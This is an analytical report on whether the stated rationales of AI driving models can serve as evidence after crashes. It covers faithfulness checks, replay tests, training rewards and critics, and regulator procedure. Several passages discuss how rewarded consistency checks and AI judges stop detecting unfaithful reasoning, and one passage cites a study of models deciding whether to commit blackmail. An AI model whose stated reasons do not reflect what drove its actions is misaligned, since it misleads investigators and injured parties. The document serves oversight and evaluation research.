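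To get more dangerous examples, the team searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and collected 15 pairs with a reliable rationale and an unsafe path. Ten of the 15 were mismatches, a similar share to the 7 of 9 above. The set has no safe paths, so it can't provide a second likelihood ratio. Annotators agreed less often on these scenes, giving the same consistency label in 14 of 18 cases, compared with all 10 double-labelled pairs in the main set.

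After a crash, investigators can judge directly whether the planned path was unsafe, because they have the trajectory and know where everyone was. The ratio is more useful to someone with thousands of logs and little time. For example, a NHTSA engineer looking for a fault across a model line could start with the mismatches.

### Why a match does not prove the reason

Foutter and colleagues proved that a mismatch is also evidence that the sentence did not produce the path. They treat faithful reasoning as a chain in which each step depends only on the one before it. The model uses the scene to write a description, the description to write a justification, the justification to choose a manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre to plan a path.

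They then define five pairs to check. Four are neighbours in the chain, and the fifth is the justification and the path. Each pair gets a value R of 1 if the two fit together and 0 if they don't, and the whole record gets the product:

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

If the model is faithful and the judge never errs, each step comes from the one before it, so neighbouring steps fit. The path can draw on the justification only through the manoeuvre, so whatever is in the path traces back to the justification, and that pair fits too. All five values are then 1, and so is F. If the judge never errs and F is 0, the model can't have been faithful in this sense.

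Passing every check doesn't prove a stated reason true. In the crosswalk crash, suppose the video confirms the pedestrian. The line "Slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" then fits the scene, gives a good reason to slow down, and matches the planned path. But suppose the planner slowed for the brake lights of a car ahead, using the images alone, and would have planned the same path with any sentence or none. Then the line had no effect on the path, and the reason it gave was wrong.

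Even in the direction that holds, the proof assumes that a step generated from the previous one will also fit it. A model that invents things breaks this assumption. In Uber's simulation, Alpamayo 1.5's text about nonexistent speed bumps failed the comparison with the scene but still affected the driving.

Real judges also make mistakes. Foutter and colleagues trained a model to make these checks, and its accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent depending on the pair. If a judge wrongly rejected one sound pair in ten, with independent errors, a faithful record would pass all five checks only 59 percent of the time. A person should confirm any failed check before anyone relies on it.

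### Replaying the log without changes

Engineers should first run the replay with nothing changed and check that it reproduces the logged sentence and path. If it doesn't, they can't tell whether a later difference comes from their alteration or from a faulty setup. The replay needs the archived model version and the logged inputs, settings and seed. It also needs the same number format and software libraries as the car and, if possible, the same type of chip.

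The sampling settings control how much chance enters the output, so an engineer who replayed the log with different settings could get a different sentence from identical images. NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super, the successor it released in August 2026, shows typical values. It sets the temperature to 0.6, which makes the model favour likely words more strongly than it would at 1, and top-p to 0.98, which excludes the least likely words. The action expert then turns random noise into a path in ten steps.

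The same seed does not guarantee the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that online language models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where they always pick the most likely word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this to servers that process several requests together. Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, which changes the totals slightly because computers round at each step.

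A car's computer probably handles one planning step at a time, so the replay should too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the stability of a model's output also varies with the type and number of chips, so the safest choice is to run the replay on an exact copy of the car's computer.

### Using many runs

If the log lacks the seed, engineers can run the model with several hundred different seeds and count how often it produces something like the logged output. NVIDIA's example code for Alpamayo has a single setting for the number of sampled trajectories and rationales. If the car braked in the crash but the replayed model brakes in only 2 of 400 runs, either the model sampled a rare output in the crash or the replay setup is wrong.

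A handful of runs is not enough. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated the same robot experiment ten times with identical simulated scenes. The noise in the action expert alone noticeably changed the average success rate from one repetition to the next. The standard error of a share p measured over n runs is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the model truly brakes half the time, it will usually brake in 30 to 70 percent of the runs in a set of 20. With 400 runs, the range narrows to 45 to 55 percent.

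Many runs describe what the model tends to do, but a crash comes from one particular draw. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a way to stay with that draw. Choosing a word at random is equivalent to adding a random number to each candidate word's score and taking the highest total:

next word = the word i with the largest s_i + g_i

Here s_i is the score, which depends on the input, and g_i is the random number. To find out what the model would have written without the pedestrian, engineers remove the pedestrian from the input, which changes the scores, and keep the same random numbers. If the log doesn't include those numbers, the method infers sets of them that would have produced the logged words. It does this only for text, so the noise used to generate the path would still have to come from the log.

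### Altering the scene or the sentence

Once the unaltered replay works, engineers can change one thing at a time. To remove the pedestrian, they must erase her from every frame of every camera. Manalu and colleagues used software to find and outline each object, corrected the outlines by hand, and compared three removal tools. Five people rated the results. The best tool scored 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, partly because it also erased shadows and reflections. The team discarded scenes in which a trace remained, such as the red glare of an erased vehicle's tail lights.

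*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added two safeguards that would suit an investigation. An independent detector verified every edit, and a second edit changed only the lighting, to measure how far the path moved when nothing relevant had changed. An investigator could remove an irrelevant parked car for the same purpose.

Suppose engineers replay the crosswalk scene with 400 seeds and the model brakes in 360 of them. They then rerun those 360 seeds with different alterations. The figures are invented.

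| Alteration | Runs that still brake (of 360) |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant parked car removed | 356 |
| Pedestrian removed; model writes new text | 36 |
| Pedestrian removed; original sentence kept | 54 |
| Pedestrian kept; sentence changed to "Keep speed since the crosswalk is clear" | 342 |

Removing the parked car from the images changes only 4 runs, so editing the images has little effect in itself. Removing the pedestrian stops the braking in 324 runs, or 90 percent. Changing the sentence stops the braking in 18 runs, or 5 percent. Keeping the original sentence after removing the pedestrian restores the braking in only a few runs. The robotaxi company could fairly claim that the car slowed because of the pedestrian, but not that the sentence made it slow.

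For the comparison to be fair, engineers must reset the random number generator just before the model plans its path. They should also run the control Uber's team used, which puts the model's own sentence back unchanged.

A sentence written by an engineer may be a poor test of how much the text influences the model's path. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied language models deciding whether to commit blackmail or report wrongdoing. Handwritten changes to their reasoning had effects near zero, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Replacements sampled from the model had larger effects. In the crosswalk case, engineers could have the driving model write hundreds of rationales for the same images, then compare the paths that follow sentences about the pedestrian with the paths that follow other sentences. Only chance decides which sentence the model writes for the same images,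 so this amounts to a randomised experiment, as long as the model draws its path with separate random numbers.

Asking the model what it would have done without the pedestrian is no substitute for replay. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) tested driving models that reason about such what-if questions before choosing an action. The reasoning changed their actions but did not enable them to identify the causes.

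### What an altered run cannot show

If the model brakes even when the pedestrian is removed from the replay, she may still have been a cause. If a car ahead was also braking, either hazard might have been enough on its own. Engineers then need to remove each one separately and both together. If the model brakes unless both are removed, each was sufficient and neither was necessary, so a logged reason that names only one of them is incomplete.

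In a replay, adding something to the scene is riskier than removing something. Foutter and colleagues inserted AI-generated hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 17 percent of cases and its path in 15 percent, but both were appropriate, for the same reason, in under 5 percent. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, so the low figures may partly reflect the artificial images. The same problem arises when an investigator inserts a clearly visible pedestrian to test whether the car would have stopped.

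An altered run also covers only a short time. It shows the path the model would have planned at that moment, but the robotaxi's next images depend on where the car goes and how other people react to it. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) considers predicting what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had braked earlier, a question that comes up in incident analysis and liability disputes. Assuming everyone else behaves as recorded is reasonable for about a second after the change, because drivers need roughly that long to react. In the crosswalk crash, the line came two seconds before the impact. If the robotaxi had kept its speed, the van driver might have acted differently in the last second, and the model can't predict how.

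A simulator can continue the drive for longer by generating new images as the car departs from its recorded route. Yu and colleagues note that their simulator produces visual flaws when it renders viewpoints that the original cameras barely covered. The model might brake for one of those flaws. The further the simulated car gets from the recorded one, the weaker the result is as evidence about the actual crash.

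A replay also does not show whether the car carried out the plan, so investigators have to learn that from the brake and steering records.

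## How training and company control affect the text

A driving model's rationale may be less neutral than a reading from a speed sensor. The model gains nothing from a court's verdict, but the company behind it has an interest in how the text reads. The company chooses the examples from which the model learns to write and the rewards that adjust the wording, and it decides whether anyone keeps the text after a drive.

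### Where the wording comes from

NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains how the company made 700,000 example rationales from recorded drives. Human annotators first watch two seconds of video, usually ending about half a second before the car starts to brake, steer away or change lanes. They list everything in the scene that might influence the next decision. Then they watch the next six seconds to see what the car did, and write a sentence linking the manoeuvre to items on their list.

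This order keeps annotators from citing things that appeared only later, but they still know the outcome when they write the reason. They have video, speed and steering data and a map view, but no statement from the driver. A driver may have slowed because she was unsure of her route, but an annotator who sees a pedestrian near the kerb may name him as the cause. Although a model trained on such sentences produces its rationale before the manoeuvre, it imitates explanations written afterwards and learns to write what an observer would find plausible.

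People verify only about a tenth of the examples. For the rest, a language model such as GPT-5 receives the same two seconds of video, then the next six seconds and the car's path, and writes the sentence. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the examples. Its grades agreed with human graders' 92 percent of the time, but a model may make the same errors in grading that a similar model made in writing. A newer labelling tool on NVIDIA's August page needs no human annotation and lets the developer choose which language model writes the sentences.

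The labelling rules also affect what a rationale leaves out. Annotators pick from a closed list of 15 manoeuvres, seven for speed and eight for steering, and record at most one of each kind. They prefer the immediate cause to the background one, so a car that stops second in the queue at a red light is labelled as stopping for the car ahead. An investigator who reads "stop for the lead vehicle" in a log therefore can't infer that the model missed the light.

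Two other annotation rules favour the developer, whether or not anyone intended it. The list of suggested causes covers other road users, signals, signs, road shape, lane markings, the route and conditions such as weather. Annotators may add others, but nothing on the list covers a fault in the car itself, such as a dirty camera. Annotators also discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving, so their sentences explain only acceptable manoeuvres. A model trained on these sentences will probably describe a dangerous plan in the same terms as careful driving.

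### Rewarding agreement between text and path

Training on examples alone left the text and the path in frequent disagreement. In one case, the model wrote that the car would stop at a junction and then accelerate, but its planned path never moved off again. NVIDIA responded with reinforcement learning, using three kinds of reward:

- **Text quality:** a second AI model compares the rationale with the example sentence for the scene and scores it from 0 to 5.
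- **Agreement:** software converts the path into simple motions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and reads the intended manoeuvre from the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. Text that the software can't assign to a listed manoeuvre also gets 0.
- **Path quality:** the path scores better the closer it stays to the recorded drive, with penalties for collisions and jerky motion.

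The results show what each addition changed:

| Training | Text quality (0–5) | Agreement (0–1) | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Text-quality reward added | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Agreement reward also added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Safety reward also added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding text quality alone made the rationales more like the example sentences but less consistent with the planned paths. A more convincing sentence can therefore be a worse guide to what the car is about to do. The text-quality reward also penalises a model for stating a cause that the example sentence doesn't mention, even if that cause affected the path. The agreement reward gives nothing for a sentence such as "something unusual ahead, unsure what it is", though it would be valuable in a crash file.

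Two papers from 2026 describe the training of Alpamayo-R1 differently. Manalu and colleagues write that it learned only from examples, while Yu and colleagues write that it also went through reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's own paper includes reinforcement learning in the method, but the results in the table come from a version with half a billion parameters. NVIDIA released the 10.5-billion-parameter model without that stage. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), mentions the 700,000 examples but not reinforcement learning, which does appear in the card for the next version, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026). Yu and colleagues' account therefore fits the published method, and Manalu and colleagues' account fits the model that outsiders can download. The rise in agreement from 0.62 to 0.85 can't be attributed to the downloadable model.

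### Pinocchio, a trained critic

Foutter and colleagues wanted a reward that covered more than the final manoeuvre, so they trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge the five pairs in their chain from scene to path. They collected rationales from annotated drives and from their own driving model, and made faulty ones by swapping parts or inserting contradictions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each pair as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 rationales, its labels matched the majority label of four human annotators 87 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The team then trained a small model on Gemini's labels to estimate the probability c that a pair is consistent.

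During reinforcement learning, the driving model received the reward

r = −(average path error) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅ + (format reward)

The format reward encourages the model to follow the required structure. The logarithm gives a single clear contradiction a large penalty. The penalty is about 2.3 for a pair that the critic rates 10 percent likely to fit, compared with about 0.1 for a pair rated 90 percent likely.

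The team trained on about 100,000 American scenes and tested on about 20,000 German ones:

| Reward | Rationales judged consistent overall | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None (examples only) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| A judge of text quality, similar to NVIDIA's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio with path accuracy | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio gained most on the pairs involving the path. The text-quality judge did better on the pairs involving the scene, where Pinocchio's judgements were least accurate. A driving model therefore improves most where its critic is accurate, and a developer could mistake the critic's weaknesses for properties of driving.

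Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training examples and also scored these results. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of reasoning as consistent, the critic learns to accept it, the driving model learns to produce it, and Gemini then scores it as an improvement. The test with inserted hazards had the same weakness, because Gemini drew the hazards and judged the responses. In that test, the Pinocchio-trained model's text and path were both appropriate in 7.6 percent of the 66 scenes, against 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

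### Why a rewarded check is a weak test

An agreement reward is the same whether the sentence guides the path or only describes a path that the model would have planned anyway.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 plans and know from editing experiments that the text affected the path in half of them. The figures are invented.

| | Matches where the text affected the path (of 500) | Matches where it did not (of 500) | Likelihood ratio of a match |
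|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement reward | 450 | 225 | 2.0 |
| After the agreement reward | 490 | 465 | 1.05 |

Before the reward, a match doubles the odds that the text affected the path. Afterwards, a match barely changes those odds, because nearly every plan matches. A mismatch still lowers them, multiplying them by about 0.3 compared with 0.2 before, but it now occurs in only 35 of the 500 plans that the text didn't affect, down from 275.

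The reward may also create a real link between the text and the path, and Nguyen and colleagues credit it with the text's stronger effect on the path in Alpamayo 1.5. They found that effect by editing the text. A high agreement score could not have shown it, because the score would also be high if the model had only become better at describing its own paths.

A check is more useful if it played no part in training. Human comparison was a better test of Alpamayo 1.5's output than Yu and colleagues' rule-based monitor, which resembles NVIDIA's agreement reward and missed many of the mismatches that people had found. The rules may be crude, or training may already have removed most of the mismatches that such rules can catch.

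To withhold a check from developers, an outside assessor has to keep the test scenes and the scoring method private, because engineers who see individual failures will fix them. Even repeated pass marks leak information. If a developer submits 20 versions that all truly agree with their text 74 percent of the time, and the assessor scores each on 100 scenes, the best score will be about 8 points too high on average, by luck alone.

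The check should also come from a different source than the training data. NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for smaller models, a critic for evaluating them and a source of labels. A developer who used it for all three would be using the same model to produce the training examples, train the driving model and evaluate it.

### The case against after-the-fact explanations

Training shapes the text before a crash. The company's influence afterwards is the subject of Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Their example is a bank that refuses a loan and must explain the refusal to an applicant who may challenge it. Their argument has five steps:

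1. **Conflicting interests.** The bank expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has no incentive to reveal how its system really works.
2. **No single true reason.** A complex model combines its inputs in ways that don't reduce to one reason. Anyone explaining a decision must first choose a method, such as scoring how much each input contributed. Four common methods gave four different answers for the same person and the same decision.
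3. **The bank makes the choices.** It picks the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, yet their explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed.
4. **Nobody can prove the choice wrong.** Without a correct explanation for comparison, an examiner can check only whether the explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour.
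5. **Checking makes the explanation unnecessary.** Even a consistency check requires the examiner to run the system on inputs of her choice. If she can do that, she learns more by testing the decisions directly.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are useless or harmful in a dispute, since they can make a decision look objectively justified when it isn't. They don't object to engineers using them for debugging, where everyone has the same goal. The second step is the easiest to challenge. "Why did the system decide this?" may have no single answer, but "Would the car have braked without the pedestrian?" has one for a given model and a given edit of the images. The company and the injured driver may still disagree about which edit to make.

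### What carries over to a rationale

Training and company control also affect the explanations a model gives after a crash. The company can ask its model the same question many times, vary the wording and submit the answer that helps it most. If one answer in 20 favours the company, the chance of getting at least one favourable answer in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

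The company still has a conflict of interest when a rationale is logged, but it has to make its choices before the drive. The model writes one sentence at each step, and if the log is intact, nobody has replaced that sentence with a more favourable one. The company also can't tailor the sentence to a crash it hasn't foreseen. It can, however, influence the wording on every drive through its labels, rewards and fixed instructions. If a developer penalised phrases such as "view blocked" during training, its cars would produce thousands of authentic logs without the phrase, and a hash chain would confirm that none had been altered.

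A rationale also differs from a bank's explanation because it can influence the model's decision. The methods that Bordt and colleagues examined run alongside a model and never change its decision, so an examiner loses little by ignoring their output. A VLA model's planner, however, may use the rationale. In Uber's simulations, a false "road is clear" helped to cause a collision, and an examiner who ignored the rationale could miss such an error.

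The fifth step holds whenever investigators can replay the crash, because a replay with the pedestrian removed is better evidence than any sentence about her. It fails if the company has kept the text but not the images. Investigators then have to rely most on the company's own wording, even though it deserves the least weight in that situation.

### What a company may lawfully do

Since American rules leave the keeping of reasons to the developer, a company has a good deal of freedom before a crash.

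A company can cut the model's stated reasons to a few words. Saving time is a sound engineering reason to do so. In NVIDIA's tests, a plan took 99 milliseconds, and generating the 40 tokens of reasoning took 70 of them. Shorter text also gives opposing lawyers less to quote, and an outsider cannot tell which motive mattered more to the company.

A company can use templates for the model's stated reasons. "Slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" might become "Slowing for obstacle", which could also describe a parked van or a plastic bag. The line would then be much weaker evidence that a person was there.

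A company can use another program to rewrite unwelcome phrases in the model's text. If this filter runs after the planner has read the original, the log won't contain the words that may have influenced the path. For example, if the model writes "keep speed since the crosswalk is clear" and the filter stores "proceed with caution", the record would omit a possible cause of a crash.

Finally, the company can record nothing, or delete the text after a few days. American courts generally expect a company to preserve evidence once it anticipates a lawsuit, but routine deletion may have already erased the text by then. Ford, for example, learned of one of the 2024 BlueCruise crashes a month after it happened. In the European Union, a court can presume a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence, but it can hardly order disclosure of text that the car never stored. However, a company can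 be penalized for leaving known facts out of a mandatory report, as Cruise was after its 2023 crash reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Possible remedies

A fixed format would limit the company's control over wording. NVIDIA's set of 15 manoeuvres is already close to such a format. A standard record could hold a code for the manoeuvre, a code for the cause and the position of the named object in the camera image, since Alpamayo 2 Super can already draw boxes around objects it refers to. Investigators could then compare records from different manufacturers. An unusual cause could end up under the nearest available code, so the format would need a code for "other" and room for the original sentence, as well as a code for faults in the car itself.

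If a company disclosed its training rewards, an assessor could see which checks no longer count as independent. The disclosure could be short. In AlpaGym, NVIDIA's tool for reinforcement learning, developers list each reward and its weight in a settings file, which a company could share without handing over the model. One example file lists −5.0 for leaving the road and −0.01 for distance from the recorded path. The assessor would also need the labelling rules, because a preference for immediate causes in those rules wouldn't appear among the rewards.

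A duty to retain rationales would address deletion but not slanted wording. To avoid the loophole in the EDR rules, it would have to apply to every system that generates rationales and cover the matching images.

Outside replay depends least on the company's goodwill, because the examiner decides what to change, and how the model responds matters more than how its reasons are worded. The company need not reveal its code. Bordt and colleagues describe a setup where the examiner submits inputs and sees only the outputs, which would be enough for a test that removes the pedestrian. To test the stated reason, the examiner must also be able to replace that sentence before the model plans its path, which the company would have to make possible. The examiner would also need proof that the model being tested is the version that drove the car. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can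 learn from such limited access, and they doubt that examiners will always have the resources for thorough tests.

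## Stated reasons in an NTSB or NHTSA investigation

An outside examiner can replay a crash only with the company's help. The NTSB can insist on that help to explain a particular crash, and NHTSA can insist on it to find out whether a whole fleet has a defect.

### The NTSB, from the scene to the probable cause

The NTSB can open an investigation without a death or even a collision. In January 2026 it began examining why Waymo robotaxis had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, although nobody had been hurt.

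Under NTSB guidance (2024), investigators hold an organizational meeting soon after they reach the scene, where they name the parties, which are outside organizations that take part in the inquiry, and divide the work among groups. In Austin the parties are Waymo and the school district. Investigators then hold a progress meeting every evening. The parties' lawyers and press officers may not attend, so a company's engineers discuss the evidence without counsel present.

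Investigators would first receive a rationale at this stage, along with the video and other vehicle data. The company's engineers would probably have to extract it, as Ford's did with the data from the BlueCruise cars. They would also know whether the planner receives the text and what the training rewarded. Under the NTSB's party form, parties may not withhold relevant information, and a party whose conduct harms the investigation can lose its party status. Since a party has an interest in how the rationale is interpreted, investigators would do better to ask its engineers for replay results than for an interpretation.

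The NTSB then publishes a preliminary report, which gives early facts but no cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation starts. If a preliminary report quoted a model's stated reason, newspapers could present it as the cause for a year or more before anyone had tested it. The NTSB could reduce that risk by stating next to the quotation that nobody had yet replayed the crash.

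The NTSB puts the factual material behind its findings in a public docket. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigation Procedures* (2022) lets companies ask the agency to withhold information. A company might agree to release the text of the model's stated reason but ask the NTSB to withhold the camera images and test results. Readers of the docket would then be unable to check the reason.

The NTSB decides the probable cause at the end of its investigation. Other agencies take no part in that decision, according to the copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile. The board could list as a fact that the system output a certain sentence but leave that sentence out of the probable cause. To write that the car slowed because of a pedestrian, it would need further evidence, such as a replay.

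The final report also includes recommendations. Lung and Carlson (2026) write in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that companies typically adopt them. But Koopman counts many recommendations on automated vehicles that have not received a satisfactory response, including several addressed to NHTSA. NHTSA left the NTSB's requests for better crash records unmet for nine years, which supports his view.

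### What the parties to a lawsuit may not use

49 U.S.C. 1154(b) bars using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over matters the report covers. Courts have disagreed about how broadly this applies. The Northern District of Illinois found in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991) that the wording, on its face, bars the reports absolutely, but noted that other courts had admitted large portions of them. A law firm's guide, *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court*, advises that courts will admit at most the factual parts, and never the probable cause.

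The bar on using NTSB reports as evidence can extend to expert testimony that relies on them. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a suit against a helicopter technology company in which the judge struck the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it.

If the NTSB replayed the crosswalk crash and found that the robotaxi would not have braked without the pedestrian, neither the van driver nor the company could present that finding to a jury. Each would have to pay for its own replay, and an expert who relied on the NTSB's version might have that part of the testimony excluded. The logged sentence would still be available because the log is not part of the report.

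Another part of the same section protects voice and video recordings from vehicle recorders that the NTSB has not made public. A court may order a company to hand them over only if a party needs them for a fair trial, and must keep them under seal. The protection also covers transcripts, including any written depiction of what a video recorder captured. A rationale describes in writing what cameras captured, but the model writes it while driving, not from a recording, so the protection probably doesn't cover it. The protection may cover the stored camera images, in which case the rationale could be made public while the images needed to check it remained under seal.

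### NHTSA's crash reports

NHTSA usually learns of a crash from the company. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires listed companies to report certain crashes until April 2028. The list includes NVIDIA and Einride as well as the large carmakers.

A company has five days to report a serious crash if a Level 2 or automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. A crash is serious if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle needed towing. Milder crashes involving automated driving systems go into a monthly report, for example when the company expects the damage to exceed $1,000. The crash in which the van ran into the robotaxi at the crosswalk would probably go into a monthly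 report, or a five-day one if an airbag deployed.

A company could include the car's rationale in the written narrative of these reports, but the order doesn't instruct it to quote the car's output. If the company does quote that output, it may claim that the words are confidential. NHTSA accepts such claims only for the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was within its operating limits. The company has to put brackets around the specific words, and the public version shows a redaction notice in their place.

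After a five-day report, the company must file an update by the middle of the next month if it receives materially new or different information for the narrative. If an engineer reads the log three weeks later and finds a stated reason that contradicts the narrative, the company may therefore have to file again. Fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

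The order covers only physical impacts, so a near miss does not trigger a report, whatever the model wrote about it. Neither does passing a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry because of a media report.

The order did lead to an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, when NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the evaluation examines whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school during drop-off.

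The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the car's speed at 17 mph. That was legal because a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier and the limit had risen to 25 mph. The remaining question is what the system took into account. If such a car logged rationales, investigators would want to know whether they mentioned the school or the parked cars, though an omission would be weak evidence that the system had ignored them. Engineers would get stronger evidence by erasing the crossing guard and the other children from the images and checking whether the planned speed changed.

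### What NHTSA can demand

During an evaluation NHTSA sends the company a list of numbered questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December about the school buses, gave the company seven weeks to reply. For each incident it asked for, among other things:

- video from at least 30 seconds before the suspected violation until at least 30 seconds after it;
- video of any help that remote staff gave the car;
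- a rendering of the scene, synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do;
- a "brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to the violation;
- further views of perception or planning if the video did not make the behaviour clear.

NHTSA therefore already asks for reasons, and the company under investigation writes them after the fact. A log of the driving model's stated reasons would give NHTSA something to compare with the company's explanations.

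The letter doesn't mention rationales, but its definition of a document includes data and computer output of every kind, so a logged rationale about an incident would almost certainly qualify. The letter also treats any copy that differs from the original as a separate document, so a company that kept both an original rationale and a version reworded by its filter would have to hand over both.

NHTSA also asked for every test, simulation and analysis related to the incidents, including drafts. That makes it harder for a company to generate many after-the-fact explanations and submit only the most convenient one, because the request would cover them all.

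In the letter, NHTSA asks for the exact software version in each car, but not for the model or for replays with the scene or the rationale changed. NHTSA could request both in a future letter about a car whose model writes rationales.

A recall follows if the company or NHTSA concludes that the fleet has a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety. One false sentence from the model in one car would rarely show such a defect, but it could help NHTSA find other cases. The agency's engineers could ask for every log in which the model wrote that the road was clear while another sensor had detected a person in the car's path.

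The company can request confidential treatment for its answers under 49 CFR Part 512 by sending NHTSA a full version, a redacted version, and a certificate supporting the claim. Outsiders may then see little of the reasoning that NHTSA has read in full.

### Tempe and Cruise

Recorded data mattered in two well-known earlier cases, though neither involved a model's stated reasons. Outside transport, the research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models, read AI agents' reasoning text in its August 2026 inquiry into the Hugging Face incident.

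In the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber's software recorded the series of labels it gave the pedestrian. A modular planner works from such labels, so the NTSB could treat them as a step in the chain of causes without first checking whether they reflected how the software made its decisions.

A series of rationales might show a similar pattern, naming a cyclist, then a parked car, then nothing. That pattern would be weaker evidence, because the planner may not use the text and some of the changes may come from randomness in how the model chooses words. Engineers could measure this randomness by running the model a few hundred times on a single frame. If the wording varied as much on one frame as it had during the car's approach, the changes in the log would be little evidence of what the model had seen.

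Cruise's reports on the October 2023 crash left out the dragging of the pedestrian. A rationale log might not have revealed it either, because a model with forward and side cameras has no view beneath the car, and its last rationale before the dragging could have been a harmless line about pulling over. Regulators needed the video and movement data from after the first impact. In its 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked for video up to the end of the crash event, which it defined to include anything relevant to safety until the car comes to a stable stop. That definition would cover a dragging.

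### Austin and the question to the remote worker

Of the three incidents, the one in Austin comes closest to involving a logged reason, because the car sent a sentence to a person who acted on it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the order of events.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.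 Nobody was hurt.

The prompt is useful as a record of an event, whether or not it faithfully reflects the software's reasoning. It shows what the system asked and when, and the reply shows what the worker told the car. Investigators can compare both with video from the bus's own cameras, which shows that the answer was wrong. They do not need to know whether a language model or a fixed template produced the question, because the worker would have read the same words either way.

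The prompt also suggests that the software did not miss the bus altogether, because it asked whether an object was a school bus with active signals. This inference assumes that the prompt's words were related to the images, but not that the planner used those words.

The prompt doesn't show why the system needed to ask even though flashing lights and two stop arms were in plain view, or why the worker said no. The worker's answer might have been due to a poor picture, a video delay or carelessness, and a recording of the worker's screen could help investigators tell which.

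The answer also may not have made the car move. The sequence suggests it did, but the car had already stopped, other cars were passing, and Waymo had earlier found that its software sometimes drove on after stopping for a stopped bus, without any wrong answer from a person. Engineers could replay the scene with the reply changed to "Yes", and again with no reply. If the car stayed put both times, the "No" made it move.

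### Waymo's explanation and the later incidents

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo had to give NHTSA a reason for the earlier incidents. According to NHTSA's opening summary, the inquiry began after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around its front, near students who were getting off. On 24 November, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. She asked whether Waymo had fixed the software and whether it would stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo refused to stop driving at those times, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

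Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company's cars try not to block priority vehicles, such as buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way, and in those cases it "reasoned that it should proceed". Waymo's staff chose the word "reasoned" after analysing the incidents. The report quotes no output from the car, so the phrase is not a logged thought.

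Evidence nonetheless supported the explanation. According to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with a software release from August 2025 that changed how the system predicted other road users' movements. The first known case came on 22 September, within days of the release reaching most of the fleet. Engineers changed the software so that staying stopped for a bus took priority over getting out of the way, and every car had the update by 17 November.

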